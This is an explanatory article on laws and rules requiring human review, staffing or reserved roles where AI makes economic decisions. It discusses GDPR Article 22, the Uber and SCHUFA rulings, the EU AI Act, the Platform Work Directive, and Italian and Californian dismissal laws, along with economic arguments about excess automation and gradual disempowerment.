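# Human-in-the-loop and human participation requirements in AI-driven economies

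## What human participation requirements are and why they are proposed

A human participation requirement is a binding rule that a person must decide, check, be present or hold a role in an economic process that could run without one. Legislatures, regulators and unions have written or sought such rules for credit decisions, dismissals, insurance claims, freight trains, driverless trucks and supermarket checkouts. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a count of more than forty government policies that call for human oversight of, or involvement in, algorithmic decisions. The number has grown since. In *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, Khan (2026), who tracks American legislation on technology and work, reports a surge of bills from 2025 onwards, mostly in healthcare, education, the public sector, journalism, critical infrastructure and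 criminal justice.

Human participation requirements differ a good deal in what they oblige an employer to do, and the usual terms obscure much of the difference. To see how they differ, suppose a lender employs 200 loan officers and then buys software that reads an application, scores the applicant and can send an offer or a refusal within seconds, without anyone reviewing the decision.

### Three kinds of rule

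Under a review requirement, a person must make or check a decision that a machine has prepared. The lender's officers would have to approve every application, or perhaps every refusal, before it took effect. The amount of work depends on how the requirement is worded. Virginia's 2025 law on criminal justice decisions requires little more than "human involvement", and Khan counts it among the most minimal forms of the idea. A lending rule worded this way would let an officer open the file and confirm the decision without checking it. A 2026 Washington State bill on school discipline goes much further and would bar schools from acting on an algorithmic prediction about a pupil without an independent human investigation. A similar lending rule would require the officer to go back to the payslips and the applicant, and the lender would need a great many officers. Some bills reward even a cursory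 review, because a business no longer has to disclose that AI wrote a document once a person has reviewed it.

A staffing requirement sets how many people must be present while a machine or service operates. For example, a lender might have to keep ten qualified officers on duty whenever its software issues loans. The rule may not specify what the officers do. Some staffing requirements contain an equivalence clause, which lifts the obligation once the operator shows that running with fewer people is as safe.

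A reserved role is a position that the law allows only humans or human-run bodies to hold. If company directors must be human, the lender needs a human board, but it could have five directors and no loan officers. Similar laws reserve particular tasks. A 2026 Illinois bill would bar AI from certain nursing work, including assessments, care plans and decisions on triage, admission and discharge. Reserving a task can be hard to distinguish from requiring human review, because a nurse who must "make" the care plan may still start from a machine's draft.

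### In, on and over the loop

In engineering, a "loop" is a circuit in which a sensor takes a reading, an actuator responds and the next reading reflects the response. A person who joins that circuit is in the loop. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the phrase has since come to combine several traditions: in aviation, the person is an operator who prevents harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, an officer who authorises an action; and in machine learning, a user whose corrections train the system.

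In current usage, a person in the loop approves each consequential action before it runs, while a person on the loop watches alerts or a dashboard and steps in on exceptions. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) defines the terms this way for software agents. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes them more sharply, by what happens if the person does nothing. When the lender's officer goes home early, the applications wait if she is in the loop, but the refusals still go out if she is on the loop.

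A person over the loop sets the goals and reviews overall results. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a hospital where a radiologist overrides one faulty output of an AI tool, and a governance committee separately restricts the tool to certain groups of patients. The committee is over the loop, though the paper does not use that term. At the lender, the equivalent would be a credit committee that sets a tolerable default rate and reads monthly refusal figures by district without opening individual files.

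Review requirements usually put a person in the loop, staffing requirements can often be met with a person on the loop, and a human board sits over the loop. None of these labels specifies how much control the person has, and *Humanwashing* (2026) makes this criticism of the whole family of terms. Crootof and colleagues deliberately count a person as "in the loop" even if she approves decisions without really examining the case, because laws so often put people in that position. It can also be hard to tell where in the process the decision is made. As *Constitutive vs. Corrective* notes, the EU's Court of Justice held in the *SCHUFA* case that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision, so an officer who signs at the end may be acting after the legally relevant decision has been made.

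### Two purposes

Crootof and colleagues list nine possible reasons for keeping a human in the loop. Most concern the decision and the person it affects. The human may catch errors, adjust for unusual circumstances, correct bias, take over when the machine fails, give reasons, show respect or carry the liability. Another reason, which they call the "warm body" role, is to preserve the job of the human in the loop. For economic rules, the nine reasons can be reduced, with some loss of detail, to two purposes. The first is to catch errors and assign responsibility, and the second is to keep people economically needed.

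One reason to require human review is to catch errors like those made by Michigan's unemployment agency, which used a system called MIDAS to find fraud. MIDAS flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not monitor and, if they did not reply, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% in cases that a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, but the comparison suggests that human review prevented many errors and still left an unacceptably high error rate. Reviewers in general miss errors partly because of automation bias, a well-studied tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, even when other evidence contradicts it.

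Responsibility is separate from accuracy. An applicant whom the lender wrongly refuses needs someone to answer for the mistake. Crootof and colleagues accept that an officer can fairly be held responsible if she has the power, information, judgment and time to decide. If she lacks these, she becomes what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for a system she cannot influence while the people who designed, bought and deployed it avoid blame.

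When a requirement is meant to keep people economically needed, employing them can be enough, and it hardly matters whether they improve decisions. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale defends a version of this aim, arguing that meaningful work matters for self-worth and community governance, and that human professionals keep an economy going by spending what they earn. But keeping human truck drivers, an example from Crootof and colleagues, could mean more accidents and more expensive shipping. This kind of protection also tends to favour people who already have the jobs.

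A human participation requirement can achieve one purpose without achieving another. Suppose the lender keeps only three skilled auditors, who pick refusals at random, decide them again from scratch and can halt the software. Wrong refusals may well fall, but 197 of the 200 jobs are lost. If the lender instead keeps all 200 officers and gives each of them twenty seconds per file, everyone stays employed but wrong refusals continue much as before. If one manager signs the day's whole batch, there is someone to name in court, but the signature achieves little else.

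Legislators seldom say which outcome they want from these requirements. According to Khan, unions and labour advocates see them as vital protection against job loss, while the official rationale is to build public trust and guard against machine error. A coalition can pass a bill without agreeing on its purpose, but then nobody can judge whether the law worked, because it doesn't state what the human was there to do.

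### How firms remove people without intending the result

At first, a lender's loan officers make the decisions with advice from software. After a year, the manager notices that the officers follow the software's score in nearly every file and asks why the firm pays them to read the files. The officers then start confirming the score with a click. Later, small loans go through automatically, then all loans except those the software marks as doubtful, and eventually a small team checks a sample. The firm saves money at each step and uses the good record of the last step to justify the next, without anyone ever deciding that people should have no part in lending.

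In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly all participants treated a human in the loop as the current default, and many expected to move to a human on the loop. One participant, speaking of the energy industry, expected that as confidence in the system grew, "we can see how we can incrementally release the human". These are a small group's expectations, not measurements. In the public collection of agent specifications that *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* examined, 36% included human approval, mostly for destructive, financial or external actions, where it is sensible to require it.

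Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, cite a finding by Bastani and Cachon that, as AI grows more reliable, paying people enough to oversee it properly becomes prohibitively expensive. If the lender's software errs once in a thousand files, an officer who accepts every result without checking is right 999 times, and her employer can hardly tell her from a careful colleague.

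A lender that would like to stop at the one-click stage also has to compete with lenders that did not stop. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that hand over control, perhaps until they can no longer compete.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model the competitive part formally. A firm pays a worker *w* for a task that AI does for *c*, so automating it saves *s* = *w* − *c*. The displaced worker recovers a fraction η of her wage through a new job or transfers, and she used to spend a fraction λ of her income on the industry's products. Her dismissal therefore costs the industry ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w* in sales. *N* identical firms share those sales equally, so the firm that dismissed her loses only ℓ/*N*. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, with the difficulty rising at a rate *k*. Each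 firm automates until it has replaced a share (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k* of its workforce, whereas all firms together would do best to stop at (*s* − ℓ)/*k*. The excess is ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, which grows with the number of competitors.

In the paper's illustrative example, a worker's wage is 100 and the AI replacement costs 30, so a firm saves 70 by automating. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products and recover 30% of a lost wage, so each dismissal reduces the industry's sales by 35. With ten firms, the one that automates loses only 3.50 of those sales. Before integration costs, it gains 66.50, while the firms' joint gain is 35. Each firm therefore automates almost twice as much as the firms would jointly choose, and owners lose along with workers. Firms would automate this much even if they foresaw the losses, because it is each firm's best choice whatever the others do. For the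 same reason, no voluntary pact among them would hold. This supports some kind of binding rule, but not specifically a staffing requirement. The paper compares six remedies, which do not include staffing rules, and finds that only a tax on each automated task eliminates the excess automation.

The result is theoretical and assumes identical firms and, in the basic version, fixed wages and owners who spend nothing in the industry. It also assumes that workers spend half their income on the industry's output, which fits a whole economy better than it fits lending. Former loan officers take out a tiny fraction of all loans. When they cut their spending, grocers and landlords lose the revenue, so the lender has even less reason to take that loss into account.

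### Why dependence on people may matter beyond wages

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from jobs to institutions. They hold that economies and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, buying, boycotting and striking, and economies and states also need people in order to function. They think this second, less visible influence may be the more important one. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, so the economy consists largely of people producing things for other people. If AI does the work, money no longer flows mainly to workers, who then have less influence as consumers and can no longer exert pressure by striking.

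States have needed their citizens for labour, taxes and military service. Following the historian Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues treat this need as a key driver of more inclusive government, because a state that wants an educated workforce and a motivated army has reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff his security forces, and they can refuse orders. The main comparison is with "rentier states", which live on external income such as oil revenue. Such a state needs little tax from its citizens, who engage less in politics, and it can pay elites and the army for their loyalty. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would be in a similar position. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "gradual disempowerment" for the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as these stop needing human participation. This can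 happen through firms, governments and consumers each following their own incentives, without a plot by machines or anyone else.

The argument rests on incentives and an analogy to oil wealth. These make it plausible that a government that does not need its citizens' money can safely ignore them, but they do not establish that a country with working elections and courts would lose those institutions if its sources of revenue changed. Governments that depended on their citizens did not always treat them well, either. The authors acknowledge that such states have also seized their people's property and murdered them, though their dependence meant that a system that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed.

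Participation requirements are themselves vulnerable to the loss of political influence predicted in the argument. A loan officer who keeps her job because of a statute is not needed in the way she once was. She earns a wage and pays tax, and if the lender may not lend without her, she can still strike to some effect. But she has that leverage only while the statute remains in force, which depends on legislators listening to people like her. Kulveit and colleagues see the same circular problem in redistribution, where people come to depend on the state instead of the state on them, and they admit that nobody yet has a plausible plan for stopping the process.

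### What the employment data show so far

Displacement, the removal of people from a task or job because a machine does it more cheaply or better, appears in some 2026 data but not in others. The most cited evidence is a Stanford study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. It found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The gap is 19% in the revision dated 12 August 2026. It arises because young workers' employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed 40% of jobs and grew by 10% in the rest, according to figures in The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds*. Lower hiring caused the decline. Across all ages, employment in the most and least exposed jobs hardly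 differed.

The Stanford economists call these patterns descriptive, not causal. According to InfoCom's *Stanford* (2026), they caution that the gap narrows once they account for education, that some of the trends began before generative AI spread, and that the ADP sample shows larger gaps than national surveys do. But the gap remains when they exclude technology firms or account for interest rates and remote work.

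Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the effect using the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without a degree. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

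Both findings can be true. A graduate who fails to get a junior programming job and works in a shop instead is missing from the Stanford count for exposed occupations, but never appears as unemployed in the survey. If AI is behind the pattern in the payroll data, it seems to be displacing workers through jobs that firms never fill. This is hard to prevent with a rule that protects existing staff. The lender could keep all 200 of its officers until retirement, hire no trainees, and still comply fully.

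## Europe's right to human intervention in automated decisions

The main human review requirement for European firms that automate decisions about people is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's central law on personal data. It has applied to lenders, employers, insurers and most public bodies since May 2018. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's overview, links Article 22 to human dignity because it protects a person from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision. Article 22 protects the person the decision is about, such as a loan applicant, and does not address the job of the person who reviews the file.

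### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22(1) of the *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*, reproduced on GDPR.eu, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as whether she will repay a loan.

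A decision has legal effects if, for example, it cancels a benefit or ends a contract. "Similarly significant" is a looser term, which the GDPR's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, illustrate with the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The lender's refusals therefore qualify, but its choice of which advertisement to show a customer usually would not.

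Article 22 prohibits the automated decisions it covers unless an exception applies. European regulators read it this way, and the EU's Court of Justice confirmed their reading in 2023. A lender must therefore involve an officer or qualify for an exception before it sends its first refusal. The word "right" had left some doubt, because it could have meant only that people may object. In that case, the lender could have automated every refusal and brought in an officer only for the few applicants who complained.

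The three exceptions allow a firm to decide by machine alone if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. A firm that relies on the contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If the firm relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. The article also restricts fully automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records or ethnic origin.

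Article 22 therefore requires a person to take part before the decision is made, unless an exception applies. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the decision can be fully automated, and a person becomes involved only if the applicant asks. A firm that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the people affected can also go to court themselves.

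### How a nominal reviewer changes the legal position

Article 22 applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, explains in *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, its guidance on the former British version of the article, that this means a totally automated process. On a literal reading, the lender could avoid Article 22 by having an officer click "confirm" on each refusal. It would then need no exception, and the applicant would lose her right under the article to contest the result. The lender would have a financial incentive to keep the review minimal, since even that would remove the legal obligation without slowing down the software.

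Europe's data protection authorities warned in joint guidelines, adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, that a firm cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies a machine's result without any real influence on it, the decision is still solely automated. Under the guidelines, oversight must be meaningful, not a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

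At the lender, an officer who needs her manager's permission to depart from the score lacks authority. If she doesn't know that the software handles irregular income badly, she lacks the competence to review a freelancer's application. And if her screen shows only a name, a score and a button, she cannot consider the relevant data, even if she is skilled. The guidelines set no minimum time per file and no expected rate of disagreement with the software, so an officer could formally meet all three conditions and still have only twenty seconds to review each file. Whether people with enough time and authority catch machine errors is a separate, empirical question.

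The ICO's *What else do we need to consider if Article 22 applies?* notes that a firm that adds a human reviewer must still assess the risks to people's rights when it bases important decisions about them on systematic and extensive automated evaluation. This duty comes from Article 35, which omits the word "solely" and so also covers decisions with some human involvement. The European guidelines add that the assessment should record how much human involvement there is and at what stage. A regulator can inspect that record, but the assessment does not give a refused applicant anyone to talk to.

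### Uber's reviewers in the Amsterdam court

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea of meaningful review in April 2023, in cases drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged signs of fraud. It argued that the decisions were not solely automated because employees on a specialist risk team had examined the cases. A lower court had accepted that argument in 2021.

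The appeal court considered the part Uber's employees played in decisions to remove drivers' access to the app little more than symbolic, and found that Uber had not adequately explained their qualifications or knowledge. It also regarded losing access as a serious enough effect to bring the decisions within Article 22. Uber had to show what the employees contributed, and naming them was not enough. This requirement was reasonable because a driver cannot find out what happened inside a risk team.

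The related rulings went beyond dismissals, requiring Uber to explain the automated systems that allocated rides and set fares, and Ola to disclose the main criteria behind drivers' fraud probability scores and earnings profiles. Although losing one ride to someone else hardly affects a driver, the system that allocates all the rides determines much of a driver's income. The court also refused to let the companies withhold everything as trade secrets.

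The drivers had won a right to information but not a right to work, so Uber could train its risk team, record its reasoning and close the same accounts again. The EU's later Platform Work Directive goes further by requiring a human to make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account.

In practice, the judgment means the lender would need records showing what its officers looked at, what they knew about the software and when they departed from its recommendation. A firm that really reviews cases can produce these records fairly easily, but one whose officers approve cases without examining them properly would have to invent them.

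### When a credit score is itself the decision

A company can also avoid responsibility by splitting the decision with another company. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a rejected loan applicant asked SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, to disclose information about their score and erase data they considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

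If that argument had succeeded, Article 22 would have left a gap, because the lender that made the decision could not explain the score, and the agency that knew how the score had arisen claimed to have decided nothing. In December 2023 the Court of Justice closed the gap by reading "decision" broadly. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all cases.

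SCHUFA therefore needed one of the three exceptions for the score itself. The contract exception fits a credit agency poorly, since the applicant wants a contract with the lender. The Court left the German judges to decide whether Germany's credit-scoring law validly authorised it.

The "draws strongly" test depends on how the lender uses the score, regardless of who signs the decision. If an officer follows an outside agency's score in 990 of 1,000 files, that figure alone does not show whether she checked them. A court could examine the ten files in which she departed from the score, or what she does when a file contains plain evidence against it, but the judgment sets no percentage above which reliance becomes strong.

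The ruling also does not directly settle cases where the lender builds the scoring software itself. With no third party involved, the question is again the one from Amsterdam, whether the lender's own officers have a real influence on the result.

### What a firm must explain

A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who cannot find out the reasons for it. The Court of Justice addressed this problem in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy. She asked the agency behind the assessment how it had reached the result.

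Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court held that this means a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The agency might satisfy the requirement by showing how far a change in the data would have changed the outcome. For instance, the lender could tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if her monthly income had been €300 higher. She could then check whether it had recorded her income correctly.

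If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the applicant's interest in an explanation. National law cannot automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake. An applicant may still have to go through a long dispute to benefit. The customer in this case was arguing about a €10 phone contract, and few people would take such a dispute to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

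An explanation can also make the human reviewer more useful. An officer who knows that a missing payslip caused the refusal can ask for the payslip. Without that information, she can do little more than run the software again.

### What the AI Act adds

The GDPR regulates automated decisions, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates the products that help to make them. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include most software for assessing people's creditworthiness, selecting job applicants or managing workers. It applies even if a person makes the final decision, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an officer decide each loan.

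The provider, the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Some measures it must build in, where this is technically feasible, and others it may specify for the customer to carry out. Together they must enable the overseer to do five things:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
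- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The deployer, here the lender, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act sets no ratio of overseers to decisions, so a lender might conceivably comply by having one trained officer with a stop button oversee 100,000 automated decisions a day. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

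*The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026) cites work by the legal scholar Melanie Fink showing that assessors cannot evaluate the five abilities in Article 14 without technical standards that do not yet exist. For awareness of automation bias, for example, a provider might print a warning in the manual, run a training course, or plant false results among the real ones and measure how many the officers catch. Planting false results tests far more than printing a warning, but Article 14 does not specify which method is enough or what catch rate would pass.

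The Amsterdam court had no numerical measure but still found that Uber's reviewers contributed too little. Kandasamy, an independent researcher, therefore goes too far in concluding in a preprint that enforcement is impossible in principle without one. But courts decide such disputes after the harm, one company at a time, while a provider under the AI Act has to establish compliance before it sells the system, and the lack of a standard is a real obstacle to doing that.

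Kandasamy is more persuasive on employment. A company can meet every requirement in the Act and still cut thousands of jobs, because the requirements apply to individual systems and not to their combined effect on the labour market.

The test will also come later than planned. The EU adopted amendments to its AI rules on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendments delayed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Until the duties apply, a refused borrower has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

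### Britain's new default and the proposal to reword Article 22

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* records that Articles 22A to 22D have since replaced it in the UK GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced these articles and largely reversed the default. A British lender may now generally automate a significant decision without meeting one of the three old exceptions, provided that it informs the applicant and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data.

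The Act also classes a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so token approval by a person does not change its status. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful. They could use this power to require real scrutiny or to accept something close to rubber-stamping.

The EU is considering a smaller change. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR among other laws (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The Commission's version of Article 22 would set out when firms may take solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them, but would keep the same three exceptions. The more important change is that the contract exception would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely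 automated means".

A lender that relies on this exception must currently show that automation is necessary for the contract. Under the regulators' guidelines, it is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists. The regulators accept that a very large volume of applications can make human review impractical. But a loan officer can read almost any single application, so on a strict reading the exception would rarely apply to lending. The Commission's wording would remove the argument that automation is unnecessary because a person could make the decision.

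One argument for the change is that the strict reading leaves firms unsure what they may do and pushes them towards consent. An applicant who needs the money will tick a consent box without much thought, so her consent does little to protect her. A clear rule with a right to human intervention might serve her just as well and give her a faster answer. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) argues more broadly that regulators' "maximalist readings" of European data law have made reform necessary. He fears that the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, is moving substance from the articles into the recitals and leaving those same regulators to interpret it.

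EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, objects that under the proposal Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. In an earlier paper, EDRi (2026) argued that the new necessity test would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards. The first objection depends partly on how courts would read the new wording, since "prohibited unless" and "allowed only if" permit the same decisions when the conditions are the same. The second objection is stronger because the new necessity test would change those conditions.

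Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 applicants a week and an officer can properly review 50 files in that time. The lender would need 20 officers to review every refusal in advance, but only one if the software may refuse people on its own and 3% of them ask for a human review. The other 97% may have accepted a correct decision, or they may not have known that they could challenge a wrong one. A safeguard that depends on people responding can fail in the same way as Michigan's fraud questionnaires.

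The member states changed their position more than once. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), published in March, welcomed a Council text that appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. By 21 May a new draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), had reworded the article again. It restored the wording of a right not to be subject to automated decisions and spelled out the safeguards, including human intervention. But its recitals appeared to retain the Commission's main point, that a firm may automate a decision even if a human could make it. Under the recitals, the firm would choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods, without comparing them with a decision by a human such as a loan officer.

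The Council of the EU settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law lists changes on research, sensitive data, cookies and incident reports, among other matters, but none on automated decisions. That does not establish whether the May wording survived. Talks with the European Parliament begin once its members agree their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Meanwhile, the original Article 22 remains in force across the EU.

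## Laws against dismissal by algorithm

The drivers in the Amsterdam cases had to rely on a data protection law that covers automated decisions of every kind. Three newer laws deal with dismissal specifically. The EU's Platform Work Directive protects people who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, protects employees in almost every industry from 1 July 2027. Italy's Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October 2026 applies to employers that use AI and took effect on 23 October. All three are review requirements, so employers may still score workers by machine and dismiss those with low scores, provided that a person plays some part in the decision. The laws differ most in what that person must do and in what happens if nobody does it.

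### What platforms may no longer leave to software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies to digital labour platforms. These are businesses that organise individuals' paid work at a customer's request, at least partly online, and use automated systems to monitor the workers or make decisions about them. Besides ride-hailing and food delivery, Human Rights Watch (2026) lists cleaning, care work and translation as platform work.

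Article 10 requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's contract or account, or to do her equivalent harm. The article has no exceptions for contract or consent, and it omits the word "solely", which Uber had relied on in Amsterdam. It protects self-employed workers as well as employees. The directive also presumes that a worker is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls her, and the platform must then prove otherwise. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) advises companies that a carefully drafted self-employment contract will carry little weight if the app in effect manages the person.

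Software may still set a courier's pay and choose which orders she receives. The directive entitles her to an explanation of these decisions and a contact person with the authority to discuss the reasons. If the platform closes her account or refuses to pay her for work, it must also give her written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. She can then demand a review, and the platform must send a precise, substantiated reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or compensate her, and change or switch off the software if necessary to prevent a repetition.

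A platform must correct an unlawful decision within two weeks of making it, but it also has two weeks to answer a worker's request for review. If a courier asks for a review ten days after losing her account, the platform could reply on time but ten days after the deadline for correcting the mistake. The explanation and review rights also exclude anyone who counts as a "business user" under an earlier EU regulation on online platforms, broadly a self-employed trader who sells to consumers through them. These traders still have the right to have a human decide whether to close their accounts, but they cannot use the directive to demand the reasons.

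A reviewer who keeps overruling the software may become unpopular with her employer. The directive therefore requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee automated decisions, to give them the authority to override those decisions, and not to dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing so. The AI Act's article on oversight has no such job protection. The directive's protection covers staff who oversee and evaluate automated decisions, but does not expressly extend to the manager who decides on a dismissal or to the contact person. If a platform gives these tasks to different people, the manager who declines to dismiss a courier may have no special protection. An overseer who loses her job must also prove the reason, because the directive shifts that burden to the platform only when platform workers claim retaliation.

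### Italy's independent decision

Article 41 of the Italian decree covers final decisions on hiring, changes to the terms of employment and dismissal, including disciplinary measures and performance assessments. According to Legal 500's *AI At Workplace* (2026), an employer may not base these decisions solely on automated processing. They require "effective and independent" human decision-making, and employees cannot waive this requirement. Italian employers therefore cannot use the GDPR's consent exception by asking employees for consent they could hardly refuse.

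Including performance assessments may matter as much as the rule on dismissal. A manager who makes an independent decision in June can still rely on a low rating from March without knowing how the software produced it. If a human had to decide the rating too, someone had a chance to notice a mistake before it became the ground for dismissal.

The decree gives job applicants much less protection because it excludes recruitment and selection, even where the software's result ends a candidate's chances. An employer could let software reject 990 of 1,000 applicants and have a person choose among the remaining ten. Those rejected by the software would have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR.

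### California's two tiers

SB 947 applies to systems that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation that assists or replaces human judgment. Productivity scores, attendance analytics and customer-rating systems could all qualify, according to an analysis in the National Law Review.

Under the statute reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may never rely solely on an algorithmic system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that "primarily relies" on the system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the human cannot corroborate it, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

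Corroborating a decision is a narrower task than making one. The reviewer looks for evidence to support the software's answer, and she may use the same data that produced it. She may also use personnel files, work samples and witness interviews, but the statute does not require any of them. She has no duty to consider whether dismissal is too harsh. If an employee's output fell because her child was in hospital, the score is accurate and the statute allows the dismissal, though family leave laws might not.

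The statute does not define "primarily relies", and the law firm Crowell & Moring expects this threshold to be the central issue in early litigation (*California's "No Robo Bosses Act" Is Now Law*, 2026). If software flags 40 of 2,000 employees and a manager dismisses 38 of them after glancing at their last appraisals, none of the 38 would have come to the manager's attention without the software, which suggests that the employer primarily relied on it. But the employer could answer that each decision rested on both a score and an appraisal, and that the appraisal weighed more. The "draws strongly" test from the SCHUFA case leaves a similar question open.

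An employee's other rights depend on the same threshold. An employer that primarily relied on the software must tell her so in a separate, plain-language notice when it informs her of the decision. The notice must confirm that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and it must name a contact for more information. She may then request a meaningful description of her own data that the system used. If the employer concludes that the score was only a secondary factor, it sends no notice, and the employee may never learn that software was used.

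The legislature partly offset this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it complied with the law. The clause appears to contain a drafting error. It applies when an employer used software for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", and "termination" appears only later in the sentence. A court would probably interpret the first part as covering dismissal, but an employer has some grounds to argue otherwise.

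A union can also waive the law's protections through a collective agreement, provided the agreement does so explicitly, sets out workers' pay and conditions, and protects them from algorithmic management in some other way. This may let a union negotiate protections better suited to its workplace, but the statute does not specify how strong they must be.

### What the legislature removed after the veto

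SB 947 was State Senator Jerry McNerney's second attempt to pass such a law. Newsom vetoed the first, SB 7, on 13 October 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reported. SB 7 would have required employers to keep a list of all their automated decision systems and to notify every worker within 30 days of deploying one, according to the CHRO Association's *California Passes Law Restricting Use of AI*. Job applicants would have received notice too. Newsom objected that these duties applied to "even the most innocuous tools" and that the bill would have stopped employers from using customer ratings as the main basis for rewarding good staff.

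In response to the veto, McNerney left the advance notices, the notice to applicants and the restriction on customer ratings out of a new bill. In June 2026, the bill was still considerably stronger than the law Newsom eventually signed. *SB 947* (2026), an analysis from that month by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a bill that required a human reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", covered independent contractors, and applied to "deactivation", the industry's term for closing a gig worker's account. The bill also banned software that predicts workers' behaviour for use in employment decisions.

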